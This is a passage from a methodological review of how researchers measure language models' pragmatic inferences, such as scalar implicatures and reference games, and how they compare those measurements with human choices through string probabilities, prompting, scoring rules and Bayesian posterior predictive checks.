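3. Compare the model with people, above all on the cases that separate rival theories.
4. Compare several models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which features the fit depends on.

The first three stages can show that a model reproduces human behaviour. Shah and colleagues regard this as at most a proof of possibility, as Suzuki and Sugawara more or less do. Explanation begins with the fourth stage. If researchers disable a component and the network stops drawing scalar implicatures but still understands literal meanings, they have learned something about how it draws them.

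The emphasis on cases where theories make different predictions is equally important. In a reference game, these are the trials with an ambiguous word, and a model can have a high overall score but fail on these trials. Shah and colleagues also recommend comparisons with established cognitive models and with simple statistical baselines, such as counts of short word sequences, which would show whether a large network is needed to explain the result.

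Their paper cites Centaur as an example of the broad coverage that makes a fit more convincing, because a coincidence is unlikely to repeat across many tasks. Orr and colleagues call Centaur's generality an illusion in a sense, because it always does the same task of predicting the next token. Both can be right, because broad coverage is good evidence that the model has picked up real regularities in behaviour but weak evidence about what produces them in people.

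Shah and colleagues also describe a close fit as necessary for a good explanation. This is debatable, since Orr and colleagues point out that scientists often explain things with deliberately simplified models that are only approximately right. For example, RSA wrongly predicts that nobody will choose the distractor, but it is still informative about the other choices.

### Simulated participants

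If language models only need to be proxies, researchers might hope to save money by using them in place of participants. An influential study by Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues repeated the test with 30 of these scenarios, then changed a few words in each to give it a very different meaning. For example, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to end in "to shave him". They collected ratings from 374 people on a scale from −4 to 4, and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur.

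On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed, from −3.9 to −3.82. Across all scenarios, the rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise to similar wording but not to similar meaning.

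That conclusion is probably too broad. Centaur and Llama did respond to the changes, though less than people did, and all four models are now old. Some of the new scenarios were also deliberately bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an "elderly mosquito". Still, the result shows that excellent agreement on familiar items may not hold when those items change slightly. This is a concern for pragmatics, where replacing "all" with "some" can change what a listener infers.

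Franke and colleagues also advise against replacing participants, partly because individuals differ consistently in how literally they interpret language. Schröder and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, object that researchers need human data to check whether a simulation is accurate, and could then use that data instead. This objection is persuasive for a study's main results but matters less for pilot studies, where a wrong prediction does little harm. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to design experiments, and Schröder and colleagues also accept language models for pilot testing.

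## Which number to take from the model

A language model's judgement can be measured in several ways. In the studies described so far, Lipkin and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of whole strings, Rakshit and colleagues compared those of "Yes" and "No", and Schröder and colleagues used ratings that the models wrote out. These measures can give opposite results for the same model and the same implicature.

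### Several numbers for one implicature

Suppose researchers want to measure how strongly a language model favours the inference from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". They could compare the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". In this invented example, after "The movie is" in the continuation, the model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.02 and "not" 0.05, and after "not" it gives "excellent" 0.01. The probability of "not excellent" is therefore 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Both continuations open with the same words, so the probabilities of those words cancel, and the implicature gets 0.0005/(0.02 + 0.0005), or about 2%.

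The sentence with "not" is one token longer, and a common correction for length divides a string's log-probability by its number of tokens. If "The movie is" has a probability of 0.05, the two sentences have log-probabilities of −6.9 for four tokens and −10.6 for five, or −1.73 and −2.12 per token. A softmax over these averages gives the implicature a probability of 40%.

Another correction measures how much the first sentence changed the probability of each ending. Suppose that without "The movie is good" in front, the model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.01 and "not excellent" 0.0001. The first sentence has then doubled the probability of "excellent" and multiplied that of "not excellent" by five. Dividing five by the sum of the two factors, seven, gives 71% for the implicature.

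Researchers can also ask the model whether one can conclude from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent, and read off the probability of "Yes". Suppose this is 0.8 and the probability of "No" is 0.2. If they sample 100 answers instead, about 80 will be "Yes" at a temperature of 1, about 94 at 0.5, and all 100 at zero. They could also ask for a rating from 0 to 100, but the model's rating need not match any of these numbers.

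| Quantity | Support for "not excellent" |
|---|---|
| String probability | 2% |
| Log-probability per token | 40% |
| Probability relative to the same ending without the first sentence | 71% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 80% |
| Share of "Yes" among samples at a temperature of 0.5 | 94% |

Every row uses the same network, but if 75% of people drew this inference, an analyst could report a very poor fit or a very good one, depending on which row's number they used.

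The first number is also likely to be low even in a network that has learned the implicature perfectly. Someone who writes "The movie is good" has already conveyed that it is not excellent, and so has little reason to say so. A perfect predictor of such writers would give the second sentence a low probability because readers draw the inference. The frame "big, but not enormous", which Hu, Levy and colleagues used in their study of unspoken alternatives, partly avoids this problem because it supplies the negation and leaves the network to predict only the stronger word.

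### Measuring and asking

In direct probability measurement, a researcher takes a model's judgement from the probabilities it assigns to strings. In metalinguistic prompting, the researcher asks the model for its judgement in words. For the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", direct measurement means comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. With metalinguistic prompting, the researcher quotes the phrase, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the same two probabilities after the question. The two comparisons may disagree.

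In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared direct measurement of a model's probabilities with three wordings of a prompt, to see how often the results agreed. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing a plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judging whether a single sentence was good English, and choosing the better of two sentences.

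Measuring string probabilities directly did as well as prompting or better in nearly all cases. The two methods also agreed less as the prompt and the task moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy suggested that string probabilities correspond to a model's competence, meaning what it has learned about the language, while answers to prompts correspond to its performance. On this view, a model that answers a prompt wrongly may still have the knowledge. They did not advise against prompting altogether, since some questions are hard to turn into a comparison of strings.

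Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explained the gap with an idea from child psychology. Young children may fail a test of an ability they have because they misunderstand the question or cannot hold all the information in memory. Hu and Frank compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability in 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The gap between the two methods was generally smaller in larger models, and this trend was statistically reliable in three of the four abilities they tested. They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training, and the easier method revealed abilities earlier.

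Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Comparing probabilities was more accurate than prompting in models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models of that size or larger. The advice to prefer probabilities because they score higher is therefore out of date for large models, at least for grammar.

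The two methods still measured different things. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers predicted its own string probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. So a prompted answer contains information about grammar, but it is not a report of the model's own string probabilities.

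In other cases, a model answers a question correctly but continues a text incorrectly. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers on surgical wards and elsewhere. When a multiple-choice question asked how likely a worker called Sam was to have anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct answer, 11%. When it had to continue a conversation about Sam, it favoured anxiety as the diagnosis before calculating that burnout was more likely (14.56% against 10.54%).

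Researchers in these studies could compare methods by accuracy because the tasks mostly have right answers. An implicature has no right answer beyond what people infer, and people differ, so researchers studying pragmatics need a reason other than accuracy to choose a method.

### What a string's probability contains

The best reason for trusting string probabilities comes from the 2025 analysis of message and grammar by Hu and colleagues. Their argument for comparing minimal pairs takes only a few steps. Let $m$ be the message, $s$ the sentence that expresses it correctly, and $s'$ a version with one error. If errors are rare, then approximately

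$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + c$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the small probability of making an error, and $c$ is a term that stays roughly constant from pair to pair. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx -\log \epsilon - c$$

When two sentences express the same message, the difference between their probabilities reflects grammar. This does not hold when the messages differ. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write about "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia, so a model that has learned the rule may still give the second sentence the higher probability.

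Hu and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the equations predict, the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences in a pair rose and fell together. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the correct sentence a higher probability in about 80% of the English pairs. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones much less well. Even with the best scoring method, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outranked a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

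They also tried several corrections for length and word frequency. One of the most successful subtracts from each word's log-probability in context its log-probability regardless of context, and then averages over the $N$ words:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\log p(w_n \mid \text{earlier words}) - \log p(w_n)\big]$$

This score and the plain average per word did better than the others, but both still left much overlap. Correcting for length and rare words does not remove the effect of the message itself being unlikely.

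The analysis concerns grammar and gives little support to the usual test for implicatures. "The movie is excellent" and "The movie is not excellent" are nearly identical in form, but both are grammatical and they express opposite messages. Under the same approximations, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the two messages, and a minimal pair is supposed to cancel that difference.

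A theory of pragmatics doesn't predict that difference either. The RSA listener assigns a probability to a state of the world, such as the movie not being excellent, given what the speaker said. The string's probability is the probability that a writer would produce that string next. The two would agree only if writers tended to state whatever they had just implied, and they usually don't.

A comparison closer to the logic of minimal pairs would keep the string fixed and vary the context. Researchers could measure the probability of "The movie is not excellent" after "The movie is good" and again after a sentence that says nothing about quality, such as "The movie came out in May". Length and word frequency would then be the same in both measurements. The correction that gave 71% in the invented example works this way. This comparison would not remove the effect of redundancy, so it too could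 underestimate how well a network has learned the implicature.

### Sixty scales and two methods

Ye-eun Cho's *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* applied Hu and Levy's comparison to scalar diversity. Cho took 60 word pairs from Ronai and Xiang, such as "good"/"excellent" and "warm"/"hot", and had GPT-4o write 100 new sentences for each. Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, all small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters.

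The direct measurement compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". Experiment A instead used prompts about one candidate sentence at a time, and the model passed if "Yes" was more probable for "not excellent" than for "excellent". Experiment B used prompts that listed both sentences and required "1" or "2" as the answer. Cho counted a result as accurate whenever the pragmatic reading scored higher.

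Prompting did better than direct measurement almost everywhere, with a few exceptions among the smaller Flan-T5 models in Experiment A. The gap was largest for Qwen2, whose direct scores were very low and whose prompted scores in Experiment B were often close to 100%. Hu and Levy had found that direct measurement did better for grammar, in similar small models.

The two methods also disagreed about which sentences invite the inference. The correlation between the direct and prompted scores was typically between 0.10 and 0.25, and for some models, particularly Flan-T5 Large, it was near zero or negative. Even at a correlation of 0.25, the scores share only about 6% of their variation, so one score is a very poor test of a theory built on the other.

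Cho then ordered the 60 word pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell from one end to the other. A slope of zero means the model treats all pairs alike, unlike people. Slopes between about −1 and −2 indicate a gradual decline. The table gives ranges across the three prompt wordings.

| Model | Direct | Prompt, one sentence (A) | Prompt, both sentences (B) |
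|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.25 to −0.39 | −1.15 to −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −1.40 to −2.21 | −1.49 to −2.01 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −1.40 to −2.37 | −2.16 to −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −0.54 to −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.46 to −1.58 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −1.21 to −2.25 | 0 to −1.91 |

Whether Qwen2 shows scalar diversity depends on which of the two methods is used. Cho concludes that neither method alone can establish a model's pragmatic competence, and that the patterns come from an interaction between the model's probabilities and the task. That seems right, although some of the variation probably comes from the experimental design.

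Qwen2's results are flat where its accuracy is near the bottom (direct measurement) or the top (Experiment B), which leaves little room for a slope. The order of the answer options is also a problem in Experiment B. Every prompt that Cho prints lists the pragmatic sentence first. If all the prompts did, a model that always favoured the answer "1" would have scored 100% on every pair. The paper describes no reversed version, whereas Hu and Levy averaged over both orders.

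The word "accuracy" is also misleading here. People infer "not hot" from "warm" much less reliably than they infer "not all" from "some", so a model that draws both inferences every time fits people badly. A slope measures only how much a model distinguishes between word pairs, not how closely its inference rate for each pair matches the human rate.

### Are negated sentences at a disadvantage?

In Cho's direct measurement, the pragmatic sentence always contains "not" and its competitor never does, and the paper describes no correction for length or word frequency. In the invented example, this difference in wording alone reduced the implicature to 2%. If Qwen2 gives "not" a low probability after "The movie is", it will fail the direct test on most pairs, whatever it has learned about implicatures.

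The prompts have this problem to a lesser degree because the negated sentence is part of the question, and the score depends on "Yes" or on a label, which is the same length either way. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) reports that comparing "Yes" with "No" is robust to differences in length. Some of the gap between Cho's two methods may therefore come from the word "not" rather than from pragmatics.

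A roughly constant penalty on negated sentences would leave the ranking of the 60 pairs intact, so the log-probability differences could still predict which inferences people draw most often. Scoring each sentence as true or false discards the size of these differences, so a sentence that fails narrowly counts the same as one that fails by a wide margin.

Rarity probably explains much of Qwen2's low direct scores, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a real failure to learn the inference. Repeating the measurement after a neutral first sentence would help separate the two. If "not excellent" trailed by as much there, the deficit would not depend on "good".

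### Fourteen ways to score an answer

Many tests of pragmatic understanding are multiple-choice, which might seem to leave less room for such problems. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, showed that it leaves plenty. They used a set of questions on seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor, indirect speech and violations of Grice's maxims, and scored four models' answers in five ways:

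- **Free generation.** The model writes an answer, and the researchers judge whether it matches the intended meaning.
- **String scoring.** The model's choice is the option whose full text has the highest probability.
- **Label scoring.** The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the most probable label wins.
- **Rating.** The model rates each option on a five-point scale, and the researchers average the ratings, weighted by their probabilities.
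- **Embedding similarity.** The choice is the option whose internal representation is closest to that of the question.

String scoring had five versions, which differed in whether they corrected for an option's length and for its probability without the story. Label scoring had three versions, and rating scales had four, for how "likely", "appropriate", "plausible" or "possible" an option was. Free generation and embedding similarity bring the total to fourteen scores for the same answer.

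Label scoring was the most stable method and did best for three of the four models, while free generation was slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the best method varied by phenomenon among string scoring, label scoring and free generation. Ratings and embeddings did worse overall. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. This was probably not just because the stronger models had little room to vary, since even the best were well short of perfect.

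Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted the proportion of people who chose the intended meaning. The most accurate scores generally fitted people best, but only because no model consistently outperformed people. With current models, which often do better than people on such questions, higher accuracy could mean a worse fit. Analysts must also choose how to average over items.

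Some findings hold when the method changes. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the same bias towards popular wrong answers with label scoring and with full-string scoring. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), the difference between a model's ratings of sentences with "even" and "only" persisted when the researchers reversed the scale or swapped its labels. But readers can't tell whether a result is this robust if a paper reports only one score.

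Psychologists call this freedom analytic flexibility. A researcher who can choose among many defensible analyses can find one that gives almost any result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires with 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and question format. Combinations that did well on one criterion, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another, such as reproducing the spread of answers. Cummins then used 66 alternative set-ups to re-examine a published study of simulated participants. The correlation between the patterns in the human and simulated data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

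These choices still matter with newer models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, studied stated probabilities in a project that included GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one experiment, asking for several estimates with a weight for each, rather than the estimates alone, raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights had changed the estimates themselves.

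Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their analysis, meaning that they publish the plan before seeing the data. This limits their freedom to pick a flattering result, but they still have to decide which score to plan for. They can base that choice on a linking hypothesis, a claim about how the model's output relates to people. If the claim is that a network's expectations match a listener's, string probabilities are the relevant quantity, and researchers need to find strings whose probabilities depend on the inference. If the claim is only that a model can replace a survey, researchers should ask it what they would ask people, and check several wordings.

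Sometimes the model's developer determines which number researchers can take. In October 2023, OpenAI stopped letting researchers obtain arbitrary log-probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, as Hu and Levy noted with regret. *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well models understand grammatical constructions, uses log-probability per token for open models but has to ask GPT-5 which of two sentences is more likely. Part of any difference between GPT-5's scores and those of the open models may therefore come from the method.

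### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models add a complication because they write intermediate text, called a trace, before the answer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) argue against using log-probabilities with such models because most developers don't provide them, and because the probability of an answer immediately after the question may differ from how often the model gives that answer after reasoning.

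*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the second quantity as a sum over all possible traces $z$, for a question $x$ and an answer $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that in the blue-square game, 70% of a model's traces end up favouring the blue square, and the model then gives the square a probability of 0.99. The other 30% favour the circle, and the model then gives the square a probability of 0.01. The model's overall probability of choosing the square is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or just under 0.70.

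A researcher who runs the model once and reads off the probability of its answer will see 0.99 or 0.01, and neither is close to 0.70. The token probability measures only how probable the answer is given that one completed trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks how the distribution over answers changes as a trace unfolds. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that an answer can be highly probable because many traces lead to it, even if each trace is unlikely.

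The sum has far too many terms to calculate, so researchers estimate it by running the model repeatedly. Kamath and colleagues asked eight reasoning models how likely one event was to follow from another, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 30 answers per item at each model's default temperature. For a choice with a true rate of 70%, 30 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 60% or 80%. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 2,100 runs per item. Averaging the answer's probability over the traces, where that probability is available, is more precise than counting answers, but it helps little when each trace nearly determines the answer.

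Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the model to write down what share of people would give each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models described a biased coin much more accurately by stating the distribution, or by writing out 30 flips, than through their log-probabilities. But a stated distribution does not reliably predict the model's own answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) asked models to predict how particular groups would answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Averaged over three models, the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the most likely answer in the log-probabilities for 37% of the questions. A model might therefore state correctly that most listeners take "some" to mean "not all" and still interpret the word differently in a conversation.

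## A reference game test of fit to human choices

A language model's score applies to one concrete question, or item, such as which word to use for a blue circle beside two particular triangles. Psychologists usually want to know how people behave across a whole class of items, called a condition. After choosing which number to take from a model, a researcher must still turn it into a prediction about people's choices and decide how to average over items. In their 2024 paper on Bayesian modelling, Franke and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on a text version of the blue-square game.

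### The game in words

They generated 100 random items, all with the logical structure of the blue-square game. Each object had a colour, a shape and a texture. One item consisted of a blue triangle with spades, a blue circle with stripes and a blue triangle with stripes. In the production condition, participants had to choose one of the words "spades", "stripes", "circle" and "triangle" to get a friend to pick out the circle. The target is "circle", which fits only that object. The competitor is "stripes", which also fits one of the triangles. The other two words don't fit the circle, and they count as a single distractor in the analysis.

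In the interpretation condition, the friend has chosen a word that fits two of the objects, and the participant guesses which object the friend means, like the listener who hears "blue" in the blue-square game.

The 302 participants, all native speakers of English, each completed two production trials and then two interpretation trials, for a total of 604 choices in each condition. Earlier reference games mostly used pictures.

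People chose the target much more often in production than in interpretation. The fitted RSA model closely reproduces their choices, and its estimates correspond to the rates in the table below. The table also gives the rates from a picture version that Qing and Franke ran in 2015.

| Condition | Target | Competitor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, text | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Production, pictures | 88% | 12% | 0% |
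| Interpretation, text | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Interpretation, pictures | 49% | 51% | 0% |

The two versions agree well, except that some people chose distractors in the text version, perhaps because they misread the descriptions.

### From scores to choices

The main language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that Franke and colleagues queried in August 2023. Its prompt contained the participants' instructions, a list of the possible answers and the start of a reply, such as "I would choose the word". The score $S_a$ of an answer $a$ was its log-probability per token. A softmax turned the scores into choice probabilities:

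$$P(a \mid \text{item}) \propto \exp(\alpha\, S_a)$$

Franke and colleagues also made the usual allowance for random guessing, an error rate $\epsilon$ divided equally among the target, competitor and distractor:

$$P_\epsilon(a \mid \text{item}) = (1-\epsilon)\,P(a \mid \text{item}) + \frac{\epsilon}{3}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.12$, each of the three gets 4% from guessing alone.

Franke and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ from the human choices, separately for production and interpretation. The language model therefore determines how the answers compare, with the human data determining how much those differences affect the predicted choices.

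### Posterior predictive checks

Even the best-fitting version of a model can describe the data badly. To check for this, Franke and colleagues used a posterior predictive check, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics. Fitting the model gives a range of credible values for $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. Thousands of times, a program draws a pair of values from that range and simulates an experiment of the same size as the real one. The model passes if the real data look like typical simulated data.

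They measured this with a p-value, the share of simulated data sets that are at least as improbable under the model as the real one. A value near 0.5 means that the real data are unremarkable by the model's standards, and a value near zero means that the model almost never produces such data. Franke and colleagues marked values below 0.05 as failures. (The paper defines the p-value with "at least as likely", but a bad model would then score near 1, which contradicts how the paper uses the values.)

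The check is lenient because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. A pass means only that the data give no strong reason to reject the model.

### Predicting each item

Franke and colleagues first tested predictions for each item separately. RSA makes the same prediction for every item in a condition because all items have the same logical structure. RSA passed the test, with p-values of 0.29 for production and 0.21 for interpretation. GPT-3.5 failed in both conditions, with p-values of 0.00.

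GPT-3.5's scores were too extreme. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was about 0.5 in production and 0.7 in interpretation, which means that shrinking the differences between scores brought the predictions closer to human choices. Even then, the predictions varied greatly from item to item, especially in production, where GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a clearly higher score to a word other than the target. People's choices also varied between items, but a plot of predictions against choices showed no sign that the two varied together.

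A few confident mistakes are enough for a model to fail this test. For example, if the model gives the target a probability of 5% on some item and five of six participants choose it, the chance under the model that at least five would do so is about two in a million.

Using only GPT-3.5's top answer for each item, as benchmarks usually do, would fit the human choices even worse. This winner-takes-all rule corresponds to an infinitely large $\alpha$, but the credible values were all close to or below 0.8.

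The failure concerns only log-probability per token, which is the most obvious score to use. But *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* compares fourteen scores, and its results suggest that another might have done better.

### Three ways to average over items

To predict how often people choose the target across a whole condition, a researcher has to combine the model's scores for many items. Franke and colleagues compared three rules:

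- **Average scores.** Average each category's score over all items, then apply the softmax to the averages.
- **Average probabilities.** Apply the softmax to each item, then average the resulting probabilities.
- **Winner-takes-all.** Find the top-scoring category for each item, then count the share of items that each category wins.

In symbols, if $S_{kl}$ is the score of category $l$ on item $k$ and there are $m$ items, the rules are:

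$$P_{\text{scores}}(l) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} S_{kl}\Big)$$

$$P_{\text{probabilities}}(l) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} \frac{\exp(\alpha S_{kl})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\alpha S_{kj})}$$

$$P_{\text{winner}}(l) \propto \Big(\text{share of items won by } l\Big)^{\alpha}$$

In the last rule, $\alpha$ is an exponent. If the target wins 70% of items and the competitor 30%, the rule predicts 70% for the target at $\alpha = 1$, 84% at $\alpha = 2$ and 60% at $\alpha = 0.5$. Franke and colleagues then added the error rate $\epsilon$ to all three rules.

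The rules can disagree substantially. This invented example has two items and $\alpha = 1$, with no errors.

| | Target | Competitor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Item 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average probabilities | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Average scores | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Winner-takes-all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Because the scores are logarithms, averaging them is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root. This gives 0.52 for the target, 0.22 for the competitor and 0.04 for the distractor, and dividing by their total of 0.78 gives the values in the table. The competitor's share falls because its low probability on item 1 lowers the product. Under winner-takes-all, the target wins one item and the competitor wins the other, and the margins don't matter.

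The rules also fit different assumptions about how participants choose. Averaging probabilities is consistent with people answering each item with the probabilities the model gives for it. Winner-takes-all is consistent with everyone giving the same answer to an item, so that answers vary only between items. Averaging scores is consistent with neither, because it combines the items before anyone has made a choice.

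The table shows the p-values for GPT-3.5 and, for comparison, RSA.

| Prediction | Production | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5, average scores | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, average probabilities | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, winner-takes-all | 0.48 | 0.50 |

All three rules pass in production, but only winner-takes-all passes in interpretation. The other two predict too many target choices and too few competitor choices there, probably because people chose the target and competitor almost equally often and rarely chose the distractor. A small $\alpha$ brings the target and competitor close together but gives the distractor too much probability, and a large $\alpha$ does the opposite. The error rate cannot help, because it only adds to the distractor's share. Winner-takes-all avoids the problem because a distractor that ranks a close third on every item never wins.

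### Right for the wrong reasons

Winner-takes-all was the only rule that worked in both conditions, but it assumes item-level behaviour that the human data contradict. Franke and colleagues conclude that the model seems to be "right for the wrong reasons."

For example, suppose that on each of 100 items, 65% of people choose the target and the rest choose the competitor. A language model ranks the target first on 65 items and the competitor first on the other 35. Its winner-takes-all prediction for the condition is 65%, exactly the human rate, but its predictions for individual items are 35 percentage points too high on 65 items and 65 points too low on the other 35. The averages match because the model's top answer varies between items in the same proportion as people disagree within each item. If the model's top answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, random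 reordering could produce an average close to the human one.

GPT-3.5's averages also had to be adjusted using human data to match people's interpretation choices. The fitted exponent for production was 1.04, so the raw shares of wins already predicted people's choices well. The exponent for interpretation was 0.43, with a credible range from 0.16 to 0.69, so the raw shares had to be flattened considerably. These estimates imply that the target won about 65% of the interpretation items, whereas people chose it slightly more than half the time. Without human data, a researcher would not have known that the prediction needed flattening, or by how much.

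Most benchmarks also measure accuracy by winner-takes-all, and Franke and colleagues show that this can mislead even when the goal isn't to model people. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and a model narrowly prefers the right one on 80% of items and overwhelmingly prefers the wrong one on the other 20%. Its winner-takes-all accuracy is 80%. If it samples its answers at a temperature of 1, it is right about half the time on the first group and almost never on the second, so its accuracy is about 40%. The relevant figure depends on how people use the model.

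The same distinction matters for hybrids like the café model, where a language model supplies a number for a particular sentence. A language model that is right only on average could give a bad number for that sentence. Franke and colleagues think language models can still be useful in such hybrids if researchers account for irrelevant variation, such as the order of the options, and test each component against human data.

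### Six LLaMA-2 models

Franke and colleagues repeated the analysis with Meta's LLaMA-2 models in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), each in a base and a chat-tuned version. None of the six matched the human choices item by item. The table shows how many passed at the condition level.

| Rule | Production | Interpretation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
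| Average probabilities | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Winner-takes-all | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

With winner-takes-all, the 13-billion-parameter chat model passed in both conditions. Franke and colleagues see this as general support for winner-takes-all as the most successful rule. The support is weak, because averaging scores passed just as many of the twelve tests and the difference rests on a single model. Counting GPT-3.5, winner-takes-all worked in both conditions for two of seven models.

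The results also give little guidance for choosing a rule in advance. The 70-billion chat model failed the production test under every rule, although the much smaller 7-billion chat model passed it under two. The 70-billion model passed the interpretation test only with average scores, the rule under which GPT-3.5 failed that test. A researcher who tried all three rules and reported the best could show a passing result for most of these models, which is the problem of analytic flexibility again.

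### How much a pass is worth

The condition-level test is easier to pass than it may seem. The choices fall into three categories whose shares add up to 100%, so two shares determine the third, and the fitted models have two adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. RSA can therefore match almost any choices that put the categories in the expected order, and so can winner-takes-all when the distractor never wins. Nearly all the passes have p-values close to 0.5, as one would expect from models flexible enough to reproduce the observed shares.

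The priors that should limit this flexibility were loose. The prior for $\alpha$ puts 95% of its weight between about 0.4 and 19, yet the 7-billion chat model passed the production test on averaged scores with a fitted $\alpha$ of about 70. At that value, an average score only 0.03 higher for the target than for the competitor is enough to produce the nearly nine-to-one preference that people showed. A difference of 0.03 means that the model gave the target word a probability only about 3% higher than the competitor's.

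The same model also passed with winner-takes-all, with an exponent of about 15. This implies that the target won about seven items for every six the competitor won, which hardly shows that the model understands the game. Such a pass shows that the model puts the three categories in the right order, but the strength of the preference may come entirely from the human data. The failures are more informative because they show that no setting of the two parameters could make the predictions fit the human choices.

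This also weakens the comparison between RSA and the language models. RSA's flexibility nearly guarantees its success at the condition level. Its success at the item level is harder to attribute to flexibility, since the same two parameters had to fit 100 items at once. But a rule with no theory behind it that predicted 83% target, 13% competitor and 4% distractor for every production item would also have passed. The item-level test mainly shows that people's choices did not differ much between items. GPT-3.5 failed because it predicted large differences between items that the data did not show.

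### Six answers per item

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much people's choices really differed between items, because with 604 choices spread over 100 items, each item received only about six answers per condition. If people are equally likely to choose the target or not, the standard error for a single item is about 20 percentage points, and about 11% of such items will have five or six target choices out of six by chance. These data can refute confident wrong predictions, as they did for GPT-3.5, but a modest relationship between a model's scores and people's choices could easily go unnoticed.

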